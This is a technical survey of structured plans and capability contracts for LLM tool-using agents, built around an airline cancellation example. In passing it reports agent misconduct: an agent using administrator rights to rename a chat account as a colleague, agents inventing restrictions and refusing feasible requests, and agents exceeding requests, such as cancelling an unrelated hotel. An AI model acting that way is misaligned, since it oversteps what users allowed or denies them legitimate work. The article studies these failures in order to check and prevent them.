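# Structured plans and capability contracts for LLM agents

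## Tool-using agents and why their actions are hard to check

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent combines this model with a program that runs it in a loop, lets it call tools (such as a search engine, a database or a payment service) and feeds the results back to it. People use agents to change code, handle bookings and move money, and some of these actions are irreversible. In the usual design, the model chooses tool calls one at a time, and nothing outside the model records what the task requires or what each tool guarantees.

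A structured plan sets out the steps of a task as data or code, with declared inputs and outputs, so that software can inspect it before any step runs. A capability contract is a checkable statement of what must be true before a tool runs and what will be true afterwards. Most of the systems that apply these ideas to LLM agents date from 2025 and 2026, but the ideas are much older and come from program verification and automated planning.

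### The agent loop

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, use the example of an airline's customer-service agent. A customer writes "cancel reservation RES123 and refund me". The agent has five tools:

| Tool | Arguments | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `Get-Resv` | reservation ID | looks up the reservation |
| `No-Flown` | reservation ID | returns true if no flight on it has flown |
| `Hours-Diff` | two times | computes the hours between them |
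| `Cancel-Resv` | reservation ID, reason | cancels the reservation |
| `Refund-Resv` | reservation ID, amount | refunds the customer |

The agent may cancel a reservation only if none of its flights have flown and the customer booked it within the past 24 hours.

The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, sends the model the customer's message, the airline's policy in prose and the list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema (a machine-readable list of the input fields and their types). The model replies with a proposed call, say `Get-Resv` with the argument RES123. The harness parses the call, runs the tool, adds the result to the transcript and sends it back to the model, which proposes the next call. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or the budget runs out.

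*ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022) gave this loop its best-known form. At step $t$, a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ picks the next action based on the context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t)$, which contains the observations and actions so far. ReAct enlarges the set of actions $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the whole of language. An element of $L$ is a "thought", a passage of free text that is added to the context and can influence later actions but has no effect on the outside world.

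The thoughts are weak evidence of why the agent makes each call. Yao and colleagues read a sample of runs that had ended in a correct answer and found invented facts or reasoning in 6% of them. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced ReAct's gains to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task, rather than to the content of the thoughts or their interleaving with actions. Developers have since moved from this kind of prompting to training models on tool use, as Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*. But a thought is still free text, and a program has nothing definite to compare it with.

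### Writing the plan first

Other designers had the model write out its plan before the first tool ran, to reduce cost. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) points out that commercial model services keep nothing between requests. The harness therefore has to resend the instructions and every earlier result at each step, so the total input grows with the square of the number of steps. In ReWOO, a planner model writes all the steps at once, using placeholders such as `#E1` for results that do not exist yet. Worker modules then run the tools and fill in the placeholders, and a final model call turns the plans and results into an answer.

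Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, also wanted speed. When asked how much Microsoft's market value must rise to pass Apple's, their planner writes two searches, `$1` and `$2`, and a calculation that uses both results. The placeholders turn the plan into a dependency graph. Because neither search depends on the other, a dispatcher runs them at the same time and starts the calculation when both values are in. If the right steps depend on what the tools return, the planner receives the results and writes a new graph. Both systems cost less to run than ReAct in the tests their papers report.

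Software can already examine a plan of this sort, although neither system was designed to make agents checkable. A program can confirm that every placeholder refers to an earlier step and that no two steps wait for each other. It cannot tell whether a step is permissible, because the plan contains only calls and dependencies, with no conditions.

### What a checker has to go on

In the ordinary loop, a program that inspects each proposed call before the harness runs it has the tool's name, the arguments and the schema. It can reject a call with a missing field or a number where text belongs. `Cancel-Resv(RES123, "change of plans")` passes these checks, but the program cannot tell from the call alone why the agent is making it, what must already be true for the airline to allow it, or what would count as success. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes tool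 protocols as machine-readable contracts. They are contracts for finding and invoking tools, but they do not establish whether the airline may cancel this particular reservation. ReAct has the same problem, according to He and colleagues, because it yields nothing that an outside program can verify.

An airline's own system may not block an improper cancellation. *GRADUS* (2026) writes out an airline's cancellation tool as conditions and effects, and notes that the interface does not check whether any of the trip has been flown or whether the grounds for cancelling are permitted. The agent has to check both. A call to cancel a half-flown trip could go through and leave the same trace in the log as a valid cancellation.

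Inspecting calls one at a time can also miss problems that arise only when calls are combined. *GRADUS* sets out a fuller policy in which the 24-hour window is only one of four grounds for cancelling, and a business-class ticket is another. If a customer's plans change and they hold an uninsured economy booking made more than 24 hours ago, the agent may not cancel it, but it can upgrade the booking to business class and then cancel. Each call is allowed by itself. A program can check whether the airline allows the combination only if somebody has written that rule down.

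*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that "a valid tool call can be the wrong action" and recounts an example. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Its chat account had administrator rights. The agent renamed that account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The chat system accepted the renaming because administrators may rename accounts, but it went beyond the agent's task, which did not involve changing user records.

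Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They judged that a task contract, fixed when the task comes in, would have reached the fault in 67% of the runs, and that an independent judge reading the unused evidence would have reached it in 74%. However, an LLM did the annotation, and these estimates are judgments based on transcripts, since nobody re-ran the agents with the controls in place. The figures are therefore a reason to try contracts, but they don't measure how well contracts work.

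### Why length matters

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it gets all $N$ steps right with probability $p^N$. At 98% per step, a 20-step run is fully correct with probability $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$. Twenty steps is a realistic length. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) reports an average of about 20 tool-calling turns for tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use across 32 software applications. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to show that the success rate falls to $s$ after about $\ln s / \ln p$ steps. It drops below 50% at 35 steps with 98% accuracy per step, and at 69 steps with 99%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate, so even a checker that catches only some of the errors looks attractive.

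The calculation assumes that steps are independent, that $p$ is the same at every step, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. If each step still succeeds 98% of the time but errors can depend on each other, the chance of a clean 20-step run can be anything from 60%, if no run contains more than one error, to 98%, if all the errors fall in the same 2% of runs.

In practice, one error does seem to make another more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a simple running sum over many turns and planted wrong answers in the history. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse a model did on the next turn, though models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. Lee compared runs of the same model on the same task. After a call to a tool outside the set that most successful runs used, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to fall outside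 it too. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law" and describes outcomes as mostly either fine or badly derailed.

The value of $p$ also varies. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran four preregistered experiments on two open models and found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the same first steps. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. It is less clear whether real agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. Toby Ord proposed a constant failure rate in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) and concluded a year later that the rate probably declines. Zhao shows that plotting success rates against task length cannot determine which is true, because a mixture of easy and hard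 tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as a declining rate.

Repairing errors may matter most. Wang and colleagues use a toy model in which a clean run picks up an error with probability 3% per step and a contaminated run fails permanently with probability 5% per step. Without repair, about one run in ten avoids permanent failure through 100 steps. If contaminated runs recover with probability 25% per step, about six in ten do. These parameters are invented, but long runs can also succeed in practice. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports computing the MD5 hash, a standard checksum, through a chain of dependent tool calls with a 196-step transcript. If each step had a constant 98% chance of being correct, a run of that length would be fully correct about 2% of the time. The arithmetic in that chain relied on checking every step by sampling each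 elementary operation several times and comparing the answers.

An agent may go wrong well before its choice of tools shows it. Wang and colleagues place the median fault 18% of the way into a run, while Lee finds no reliable difference between the tools that successful and failing runs call until past the halfway mark. These findings can both be right if the early fault is a false belief and the agent keeps calling the usual tools while acting on it. A program that monitored only tool names would then be unable to detect the fault until the second half of the run.

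### The airline task in two forms

Someone who knew the airline's rules might write down these calls for RES123:

```
1  Get-Resv(RES123)
2  No-Flown(RES123)
3  Hours-Diff(booking time from 1, now)
4  Cancel-Resv(RES123, "change of plans")
5  Refund-Resv(RES123, amount from 1)
```

The steps are in the right order, with both checks before the cancellation, but step 4 follows step 2 whatever step 2 returns. A program could confirm that the agent's calls match the list, but an agent that followed the list exactly would cancel a reservation even if one of its flights had already been flown.

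The other way to write the task starts from the outcome. The request demands that RES123 end up cancelled and that the customer get back the amount on the reservation's record. If the rules forbid it, the reservation and the money stay as they were and the customer learns why. These are the task requirements, and no tool appears in them. Next to them stand the capabilities that the task needs, each with its conditions:

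| Capability | What must hold before | What holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read a reservation | the reservation exists | the agent has the booking time and the amount paid |
| Find out whether a flight has flown | the reservation exists | the agent has the answer, yes or no |
| Work out time since booking | the agent has the booking time | the agent has the number of hours |
| Cancel a reservation | it is active, no flight has flown, at most 24 hours have passed | the reservation is cancelled |
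| Refund a reservation | it is cancelled, and the amount comes from its record | the customer has the money |

With this table, a program can check whether every required result appears in the right-hand column. If the airline had no refund tool, the program would detect that nothing could produce the refund before the agent acted on the booking. The program can also look for an earlier step that makes each condition in the middle column true. For the cancellation, this reveals a gap in the call list. The flown check returns an answer, but cancelling requires that answer to be no, so the plan has to branch. The program can also trace the refund amount to its source and accept a different tool that fits the same description. After the run, it can read the reservation again to check whether the cancellation took effect.

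These checks test a plan only against the rules somebody wrote down. Under the policy in *GRADUS*, a customer with insurance and a covered reason may cancel after three days. A plan that satisfied the two rules here would refuse that customer's cancellation and still pass every check.

"Capability" in this table means what a tool can do for a task, described separately from the tool itself. Lee instead uses the word for a model's ability, and distinguishes capability failures, where the model lacks the skill, from reliability failures, where it succeeds on one run and fails on the next. In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable token that permits its holder to perform a certain operation on a certain object. These senses are distinct, so the airline can have a cancellation tool even if the model is too weak to fill in the arguments properly or the agent lacks the credential for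 this customer's booking.

### Conditions before and after

The table's two columns of conditions go back to program verification. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Tony Hoare introduced statements now written as $\{P\}\ C\ \{Q\}$, which mean that if the precondition $P$ holds when program $C$ starts, and $C$ finishes, then the postcondition $Q$ holds. Such statements can be chained, because $\{P\}\ C_1\ \{R\}$ and $\{R\}\ C_2\ \{Q\}$ together imply $\{P\}\ C_1; C_2\ \{Q\}$. A proof about a long program can therefore use the conditions of each part without going back into its code. Bertrand Meyer's design by contract, which he built into the programming language Eiffel in the 1980s, moved the conditions into running software. It made the caller (here, the agent) responsible for the precondition and the routine (the tool) responsible for the postcondition, so the condition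 that fails indicates which of them is at fault.

Automated planning uses the same pair of conditions to find a program where Hoare wanted to prove one correct. STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, treats the world as a set of facts. An action has preconditions and effects, the effects being the facts that it adds and the facts that it deletes, and every other fact stays as it was. Given the starting facts and a goal, the planner searches for a sequence in which each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) of 1998 gave planners a common notation. In it, with `recent` for a booking made in the past 24 hours, cancelling looks like this:

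```
(:action cancel
  :parameters (?r - reservation)
  :precondition (and (active ?r) (not (flown ?r)) (recent ?r))
  :effect (and (cancelled ?r) (not (active ?r))))
```

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) extends this picture to agents. It defines a plan as a finite sequence of tool actions, each paired with the state before it, and the plan satisfies a safety property if the trace it produces does. The fit is imperfect because classical planning, in its basic form, assumes that the planner has all the relevant facts at the start and that every action has exactly its listed effects. The airline agent cannot know whether a flight on RES123 has flown until it calls `No-Flown`, and what `Cancel-Resv` does depends on code that the agent's builders may never have seen.

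## Stating what a task requires

Before a program can compare a plan with the task requirements, somebody has to write them down. The airline's customer wrote only "cancel reservation RES123 and refund me". Designers usually separate the information that an agent must obtain from the outcomes that it must bring about, and they record which requirement supplies the input for which. For RES123 the list could look like this:

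| | Requirement | Kind | Input from | Applies when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | The booking time of RES123 and the amount paid | information | the customer's message | always |
| R2 | Whether any flight on RES123 has flown | information | the customer's message | always |
| R3 | Hours since booking | information | R1 | always |
| R4 | RES123 is cancelled | outcome | R2, R3 | no flight has flown and at most 24 hours have passed |
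| R5 | The customer has the amount paid back | outcome | R1, R4 | R4 is met |
| R6 | The customer knows why the airline refused | outcome | R2, R3 | the conditions of R4 fail |
| C1 | No other reservation changes | constraint | | always |

Only R4 and R5 come from the customer's own words. The airline's policy adds R2, R3 and the conditions on R4, and R1 is included because R3 and R5 depend on it. R6 and C1 are guesses about what the customer and the airline would want but didn't state, and another author might have left them out.

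### A graph for an agent that operates a phone

*From Interaction to Capability* (Chen, Li and Qin, 2026) has an LLM write such a list. Its system, Task Advancement Memory (TAM), is for agents that use phone apps by reading the screen, tapping and typing. These agents easily lose a fact once they leave the app that displayed it.

Before the agent opens any app, a compiler (an LLM with a fixed prompt) uses the instruction and a template to write the task's requirements as structured data. Each entry records whether it is information to obtain or a visible effect to achieve, which fields its value must have, which other requirements it depends on, and what would count as evidence for it. An entry can also have a condition, as R4 does. If the instruction includes a recipient or message text, the compiler attaches that value to the outcome it belongs to. Ordinary code then resolves the references,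 checks the field types, and limits the graph of requirements to about 12 by default, without dropping any that a remaining requirement needs. A request to read an event's details and notify a contact becomes three entries: the event's details, the contact's address, and a sent notification that depends on both.

Every requirement starts unresolved and becomes established once an observation satisfies its evidence rule. TAM treats text typed into a form as a draft and a tap on "Save" as an attempt. Only a confirmation on the screen counts as evidence of the outcome. The agent then sees the frontier, which is the set of requirements it can work on now. A requirement is in the frontier if it is unresolved, all its inputs are established, and its condition, if it has one, holds in the current state.

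In the airline task, the frontier would at first contain R1 and R2. Reading the reservation would add R3. R4 could enter only after the agent had established R2 and R3 and the answers permitted a cancellation; otherwise R6 would enter. The agent still chooses every tap, and the graph only changes what the agent sees when choosing.

### A record with checks attached

In StructAgent, which Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built for desktop computers, the LLM that writes the requirements also receives the first screenshot and a text list of the controls on it. It can therefore attach a concrete check to each outcome, such as searching a file for a pattern, comparing the browser's address, reading a spreadsheet cell or running a read-only system command.

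The prompt calls for a short chain of milestones. A state belongs in the chain if losing it would force the agent to redo other work too. An open menu fails this test, so it stays out of the record and the planner handles it. Each milestone is pending, verified or invalidated. The planning and acting components can claim progress, but only a separate verifier can change a milestone's status, and it can withdraw a status if later evidence contradicts it. In one run, the agent appeared to have exported an image from a document, but the verifier found no such file and left the milestone pending. The agent tried again until the file was on the disk.

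### Needs written as contracts

*AgriAgent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for farming tasks that specifies what each step of a plan requires. Simple questions go straight to a set of language and vision models. For complex tasks, several LLM "supervisors" draft plans as graphs, then criticise, defend and revise them. Each step of the resulting plan gets a need contract that lists the required capability, input schema, output schema, preconditions, execution constraints and success criteria.

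For R5, the capability would be refunding a reservation. Its inputs would be a reservation ID and an amount, and its output would be a payment confirmation. The precondition would be that the reservation is cancelled, the constraint would be that the amount matches the record, and the success criterion would be that the payment has gone through.

AgriAgent then searches its registered tools for one that fits. If none does, or if the candidates keep failing, another component writes a new tool from the contract. With 506 tools and Qwen3-32B, the search ranked a correct tool first in 90.7% of single-tool cases, compared with 32.0% when the model chose from a shortlist in its prompt. But a need contract describes a step already in the plan, so the system will look for a good tool even if the step doesn't belong there.

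### How much the records help

| System | Test | Plain agent | With the system | Best rival in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAM | MobileWorld, 117 phone tasks | 12.0% | 34.2% | 29.1% |
| TAM | SPA-Bench, 50 tasks in single apps | | 57.0% | 53.7% |
| StructAgent | OSWorld-Verified, desktop tasks, Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0% | 46.9% | 43.3% |
| StructAgent | the same, Qwen3.5-27B | 31.6% | 62.2% | 60.2% |
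| StructAgent | the same, MiniMax-M3 | 75.2% | 78.9% | |
| AgriAgent | 1,000 farming tasks, Qwen3-32B, score from an LLM judge | 0.079 (ReAct) | 0.776 | 0.354 (plan-and-execute) |

All three systems beat a plain agent, mostly by a wide margin, but the requirement record is only one part of each system. The TAM results come closest to isolating the record's effect. With the requirement graph and its updates but none of TAM's other memory, the agent solved 33 of the MobileWorld tasks (28.2%), compared with 14 for the plain agent. A competing agent that manages its own running notes solved 34. Much of the gain may therefore come from keeping facts available to the agent, which doesn't require a graph.

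Chen and colleagues also tested a version that kept the facts and open requirements but removed the links between them and the guidance based on those links. They looked at 20 cases in which the agent had to enter values it had found elsewhere. It began typing with all the values ready in 40% of cases with the links and 20% without. After corrections, though, it got everything right in 40% of cases with the links and 35% without, a difference of one case.

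StructAgent introduced the record together with a planner, a memory of past runs and a new verifier, and no experiment removes the record alone. The gains were largest in office programs, where a check can read files and cells. On tasks that span several applications, StructAgent with Qwen3.5-27B scored 44.5%, while its rival Agent S3 scored 54.0%. This weakens the case for the idea, because links between requirements should matter most when the agent carries information from one application to another. By contrast, TAM led its best rival by 8.1 points on tasks with several applications and by 1.8 points on tasks with one.

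At least part of AgriAgent's large lead comes from the baselines' many empty answers, which the judge gave no credit. Among non-empty answers from Qwen3-32B, AgriAgent scored 0.785 and plan-and-execute 0.736. Yang and colleagues also tested a variant labelled "w/o-fb", presumably without feedback. With the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, this variant scored 0.375, slightly below plan-and-execute at 0.396, while the full system reached 0.719. They did not test a variant that removes only the contracts.

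### Requirements from possible harms

A passenger who wants a refund will not think to ask the agent to keep other passengers' details private. Engineers who build aircraft and medical devices find such requirements by starting from what could go wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises one of their methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which the analyst works from losses to hazards, then to the unsafe control actions that would cause those hazards, and finally to safety constraints.

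Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt the method to a calendar agent that can list events, change events and send email. In their example, a user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. No attacker is involved, and each call is an ordinary use of its tool.

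The analysis begins with the people affected, who here are the user and the other attendees. The analyst lists what each of them values and turns each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so the loss is a leak. The attendees value timely news, so the loss is a late notice. The analyst then asks which behaviour of the agent could cause each loss, decides which losses matter enough to prevent, and writes requirements against them. Because a program cannot enforce a sentence such as "do not include private information", the last step turns each requirement into a rule about data or about the order of calls:

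| Loss | Requirement | Enforceable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Private information leaks | Notification emails contain only essential event details, unless the user authorises more | No `send_email` call may carry data that is private to the recipient, and information derived from private data is at least as private |
| Attendees hear of a change too late | After changing an event, the agent promptly notifies all other attendees | One `send_email` to every attendee directly follows each `update_event` |

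Software outside the agent would then block forbidden flows, insist on required ones, let safe ones through and ask the user about the rest.

Some meaning changes even in this small example. "Promptly" is about time, while "directly follows" is about order, so an agent that waited a day and then sent the emails would satisfy the rule. The privacy rule works only if every piece of data is labelled correctly, and Doshi and colleagues want tools to supply the labels. They tested the rules in Alloy, a program that searches a formal model for counterexamples up to a certain length. Alloy quickly found a leak without the rules and none with them. This shows that the rules are adequate for the model, but nobody has yet run them on a working agent.

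For the airline, the same analysis could start from lost revenue and identify the trick described in *GRADUS*, upgrading a booking to business class so that it can be cancelled. The airline would do this analysis once, and the resulting rules would apply to every customer's request. The approach suits agents with a narrow job. Doshi and colleagues think precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose agent because its scope is so wide. Using an LLM for the analysis saves labour but adds hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an LLM-based analysis tool and finds, among other things, that a tampered system description could steer the tool's conclusions.

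### Misread requests

A customer might write "cancel RES123 unless you can move it to Friday". The list must then also include whether a Friday flight is available, and R4 applies only if none is. If the compiler drops the "unless" clause, it produces the same list as before. The agent confirms that the booking is recent and that none of its flights has been flown, cancels it, refunds the right amount and reads the record again. Every check passes, even though the agent never checked whether the customer could fly on Friday instead.

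LLMs make such mistakes when they translate ordinary language into formal statements. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL kept the meaning of the original, although most were valid PDDL. A syntax check would have accepted nearly all the wrong ones.

Models seem good at identifying the parts of a requirement but worse at combining them. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested the translation of 112 aerospace requirements into temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. The model found 98.5% of the basic statements but often combined them wrongly. In one case, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, read an "unless" clause as a plain "not" when the clause meant "until". *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) used a rule that only the person who started a call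 may talk and everyone else may only listen. The resulting formulas often covered only the speaker or only the listeners.

LLMs also often omit requirements. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026), an LLM extracted requirements from technical documents and missed 28 of the 71 on the reference list. It often left out prerequisites, guarantees that a task finishes, and ways of detecting failure. Of the requirements it wrote, 81.8% matched the reference at least partly, so a person who reviewed only its output would have found most of it reasonable and might not have noticed the gaps.

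These figures come from engineering documents, which are denser than most requests to an agent, and partly from older models. Error rates could be much lower for current agents and everyday requests. Agents do make similar mistakes, though. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes agents that invent a restriction and refuse a feasible request, and agents that take an irreversible step on one item before checking the rest of the order. *HINTBench* (2026) gives examples of agents doing more than the user asked, such as booking a hotel when the request was only for a comparison.

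StructAgent's failure analysis would not easily reveal a requirement that was wrong from the start. Wu and colleagues sorted 83 failed runs into six types, including execution errors and errors in verifying the state, but none of the types covers this case. They do allow for the possibility in their prompts. A final auditor rereads the user's instruction before the system accepts a task as complete, and its prompt includes a warning that the attached checks are "ONE LLM's guess at success".

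### Quoting, asking and showing

One remedy, used in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026), is to make the model that parses the request cite a passage from the user's messages for every operation it lists. The model still judges whether the passage expresses that operation. Requiring a citation helps against invented requirements, because they have no passage to cite. It helps less against omissions, since the model in the Friday example could accurately quote "cancel RES123" and still lose the rest of the sentence. A program could look for words that no requirement cites, but it would need some way to tell an ignored condition from a polite phrase.

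Another remedy is for the agent to ask the user. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured when this would help by making the goal, context or constraints of 48 tasks either ambiguous or missing. It tested five models in four harnesses, with 20,160 runs in all. Unclear goals cut the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Part of that fall is built into the test, which scored agents on rules nobody had told them. The same thing can happen in real use, when a user has a rule in mind and forgets to mention it.

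The agents in these runs could ask questions but got no reply. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the fully specified task. This removed much of the unfinished work but few of the violations, probably because an agent without a clear goal gets stuck and asks, while an agent that hasn't been told about a constraint can finish without seeing a reason to ask. Clarification that depends on the agent noticing a gap will therefore miss many of the harmful gaps.

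The system can also show the user the requirements before it acts. For RES123 it might write, "I will cancel RES123 and refund the full amount. I will not change any other booking." A customer who had asked about Friday would probably object. This lets the only person who knows what the request meant check the requirements, with one message for the whole task instead of one for every call. However, people notice a wrong line more easily than a missing one, and Doshi and colleagues warn that users who receive too many confirmation requests stop reading them. So it makes sense to save this step for tasks with irreversible outcomes and to keep the list short.

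### What requests leave out

Even a perfect translation covers only what the user wrote. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which a simple request came with unstated requirements about privacy, accessibility, the risk of serious damage or the user's circumstances. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios in early 2026, and newer models may do better. The agents could have discovered these requirements by exploring the simulated environment. An agent that compiles its requirements from the instruction alone, as TAM does, would therefore have to add to the list as it learns more.

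Side effects are harder to list because a user could object to an unlimited number of them. A constraint like C1 covers many of them at once by ruling out every change except the requested ones. In one *HINTBench* case that such a constraint would catch, an agent told to cancel tonight's restaurant table also cancels tomorrow's hotel.

But taken literally, "nothing else changes" forbids too much. Cancelling a flight frees a seat and sends a confirmation email, and it might also void a discount on a hotel booked with the ticket. The customer would object only to losing the discount. A program could warn the customer beforehand only if the cancellation tool's description mentioned the discount.

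## Stating what a tool needs and what it guarantees

Tool documentation often contains conditions and side effects, but in prose that a program cannot check. The reference page *cancelTicketReservation( )*, from the website host Wix, describes a function much like the airline's cancellation tool. According to the prose, the function works only on pending or confirmed reservations, puts the tickets back on sale and is irreversible. The machine-readable part has one required text field, the reservation's ID, and a type for the reply. A program that read only this part would accept a call to cancel any reservation, whatever its status.

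A capability contract turns such prose into conditions that software can test. Each kind of condition catches errors that the weaker ones miss, but the checker needs more information to test it. For the airline's `Cancel-Resv`, with the two rules used so far, the contract could grow like this:

| What the contract covers | Clause for `Cancel-Resv` | Error it newly catches | What the checker must read |
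|---|---|---|---|
| Field names and types | `reservation_id` and `reason`, both text, both required | the agent leaves out the reason | the call |
| Value ranges | the ID is "RES" and three digits, and the reason is on a fixed list | the agent sends the customer's name as the ID | the call |
| Preconditions | the reservation is active, no flight has flown, at most 24 hours have passed since booking | the agent cancels a half-flown trip | the call and the state of the booking |
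| Postconditions on the result | the reply contains the same ID and the status "cancelled" | the tool returns an empty reply and the agent reports success | the call and the reply |
| Effects | RES123 stops being active, its seats go back on sale, no other reservation changes | the seats stay blocked, or a later step needs an active booking | the state before and after, or the rest of the plan |
| Risk, reversibility and time limits | nobody can restore the booking, the customer must confirm, and the flown check is good for five minutes | the agent cancels without asking, or relies on yesterday's check | the clock and the customer's answer |

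### Checking the call itself

Designers usually write types and ranges in JSON Schema, a notation for describing structured data. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Improving Tool-Call Reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* shows how much it can express, using a money-transfer tool as an example. The tool's older schema mentions only in a field's description that transfers over $10,000 need an approval code, so a $50,000 transfer without a code passes validation. The stricter schema requires the code whenever the amount exceeds $10,000. It also accepts the fields of either an internal transfer or a wire transfer, but not a mixture. When a call fails validation, the agent gets an error that identifies the problem and can correct the call before any money moves.

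A schema can require a code, but it can't verify that anybody approved the transfer. In the foundation's demonstration, the code is a fixed string printed in the schema, so the agent can copy it. According to the post, a real bank would have to verify approval on its own server. The airline would have the same problem with `reason`, because an agent can choose a permitted reason that isn't true. JSON Schema also has no standard way to compare two fields, so it can't require a return date to fall after the departure date.

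### Checking the world

A well-formed ID such as RES999 may not match any reservation. To test a precondition, a checker has to query the airline's system or keep a record of what earlier calls returned. That record may lack the answer, so the contract also needs a rule for unknown facts. For a cancellation, it is sensible to block the call, since the agent can then run `No-Flown` and try again.

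A tool's result, the reply that the agent receives, is also different from its effect. A tool can send a good reply without changing everything it should, and a contract that covered only the reply would miss this. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, found an example in the simulated airline of tau2-bench, a widely used test for agents. The airline's `cancel_reservation` tool never puts the seats back on sale. After a test cancellation, the seat count was 0 with the original tool and 3 with a repaired one.

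Bellibatlu and colleagues write one contract file per tool, with separate clauses for preconditions, effects and a "frame", which rules out any other change, as C1 does in the airline's task requirements. Somebody still has to think of each effect. The clause about seats is based on a log line the programmers had left, "Seats release not implemented!!!", which agents never see.

Effects include the facts that a call makes false, which STRIPS lists as deletions. Suppose a plan cancels reservation RES123 and then moves it to Friday. Both steps require the reservation to be active, and it is active when the plan starts. A checker that tested every precondition against the starting state would accept the plan. If the contract states that cancelling ends the active status, a checker that applies each step's effects before checking the next can reject the plan before the agent calls anything.

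A list of a tool's effects is not enough for the harness to decide when to ask for confirmation. Cancelling a flight puts the seats back on sale, and another passenger may buy them, so booking the same flight again is not a reliable way to undo the cancellation. If the contract marks the call as irreversible, the harness can ask the customer to confirm it but run lookups without asking. The contract can also set time limits on facts that change without any action by the agent. For example, `No-Flown` can correctly return yes at 9:00, but that answer is wrong by 9:30 if the plane has left.

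### What the Model Context Protocol can express

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting tools to models. A server offers tools, and the harness contains a client that lists and calls them. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the version dated 28 July 2026, defines the fields of a tool description. The airline could fill them in like this:

```
{
  "name": "cancel_reservation",
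  "description": "Permanently cancels an unflown booking under 24 hours old.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "reservation_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^RES[0-9]{3}$" },
      "reason": { "enum": ["change of plans", "illness", "other"] }
    },
    "required": ["reservation_id", "reason"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "status": { "const": "cancelled" } },
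    "required": ["status"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": true }
}
```

According to the Model Context Protocol's changelog, the July version allows any JSON Schema 2020-12 keyword in both the input and output schemas, so they can now express conditional rules like the bank's. The output schema is optional, but if a server provides one, its structured results must conform to it, and the client should check that they do. An output schema can express part of the postcondition, but it can't require the ID in the reply to match the ID in the call, because each schema describes one piece of data on its own.

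The annotations are four yes-or-no hints about behaviour. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, reviewed them in March 2026, and the Model Context Protocol's blog gives these defaults:

| Hint | Question | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | no |
| `destructiveHint` | If it changes things, can it destroy as well as add? | yes |
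| `idempotentHint` | Can the agent safely repeat the same call? | no |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it reach outside its local environment? | yes |

By default, a tool with no hints is treated as one that may destroy data. But a server could label a deletion tool read-only, so clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. The hints are also coarse, because `destructiveHint` has one value for the whole tool and is the same for a $50 booking as for a $5,000 one.

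MCP has no fields for preconditions on the state of the world, specific effects or time limits, so these can go only in the tool's prose description. If a call breaks a precondition that the server enforces, the server can return an error, such as the specification's example "Invalid departure date: must be in the future". The agent learns of the rule from this error and can then correct its call. If the server doesn't enforce the precondition, as with the cancellation tool in *GRADUS*, the agent gets no error.

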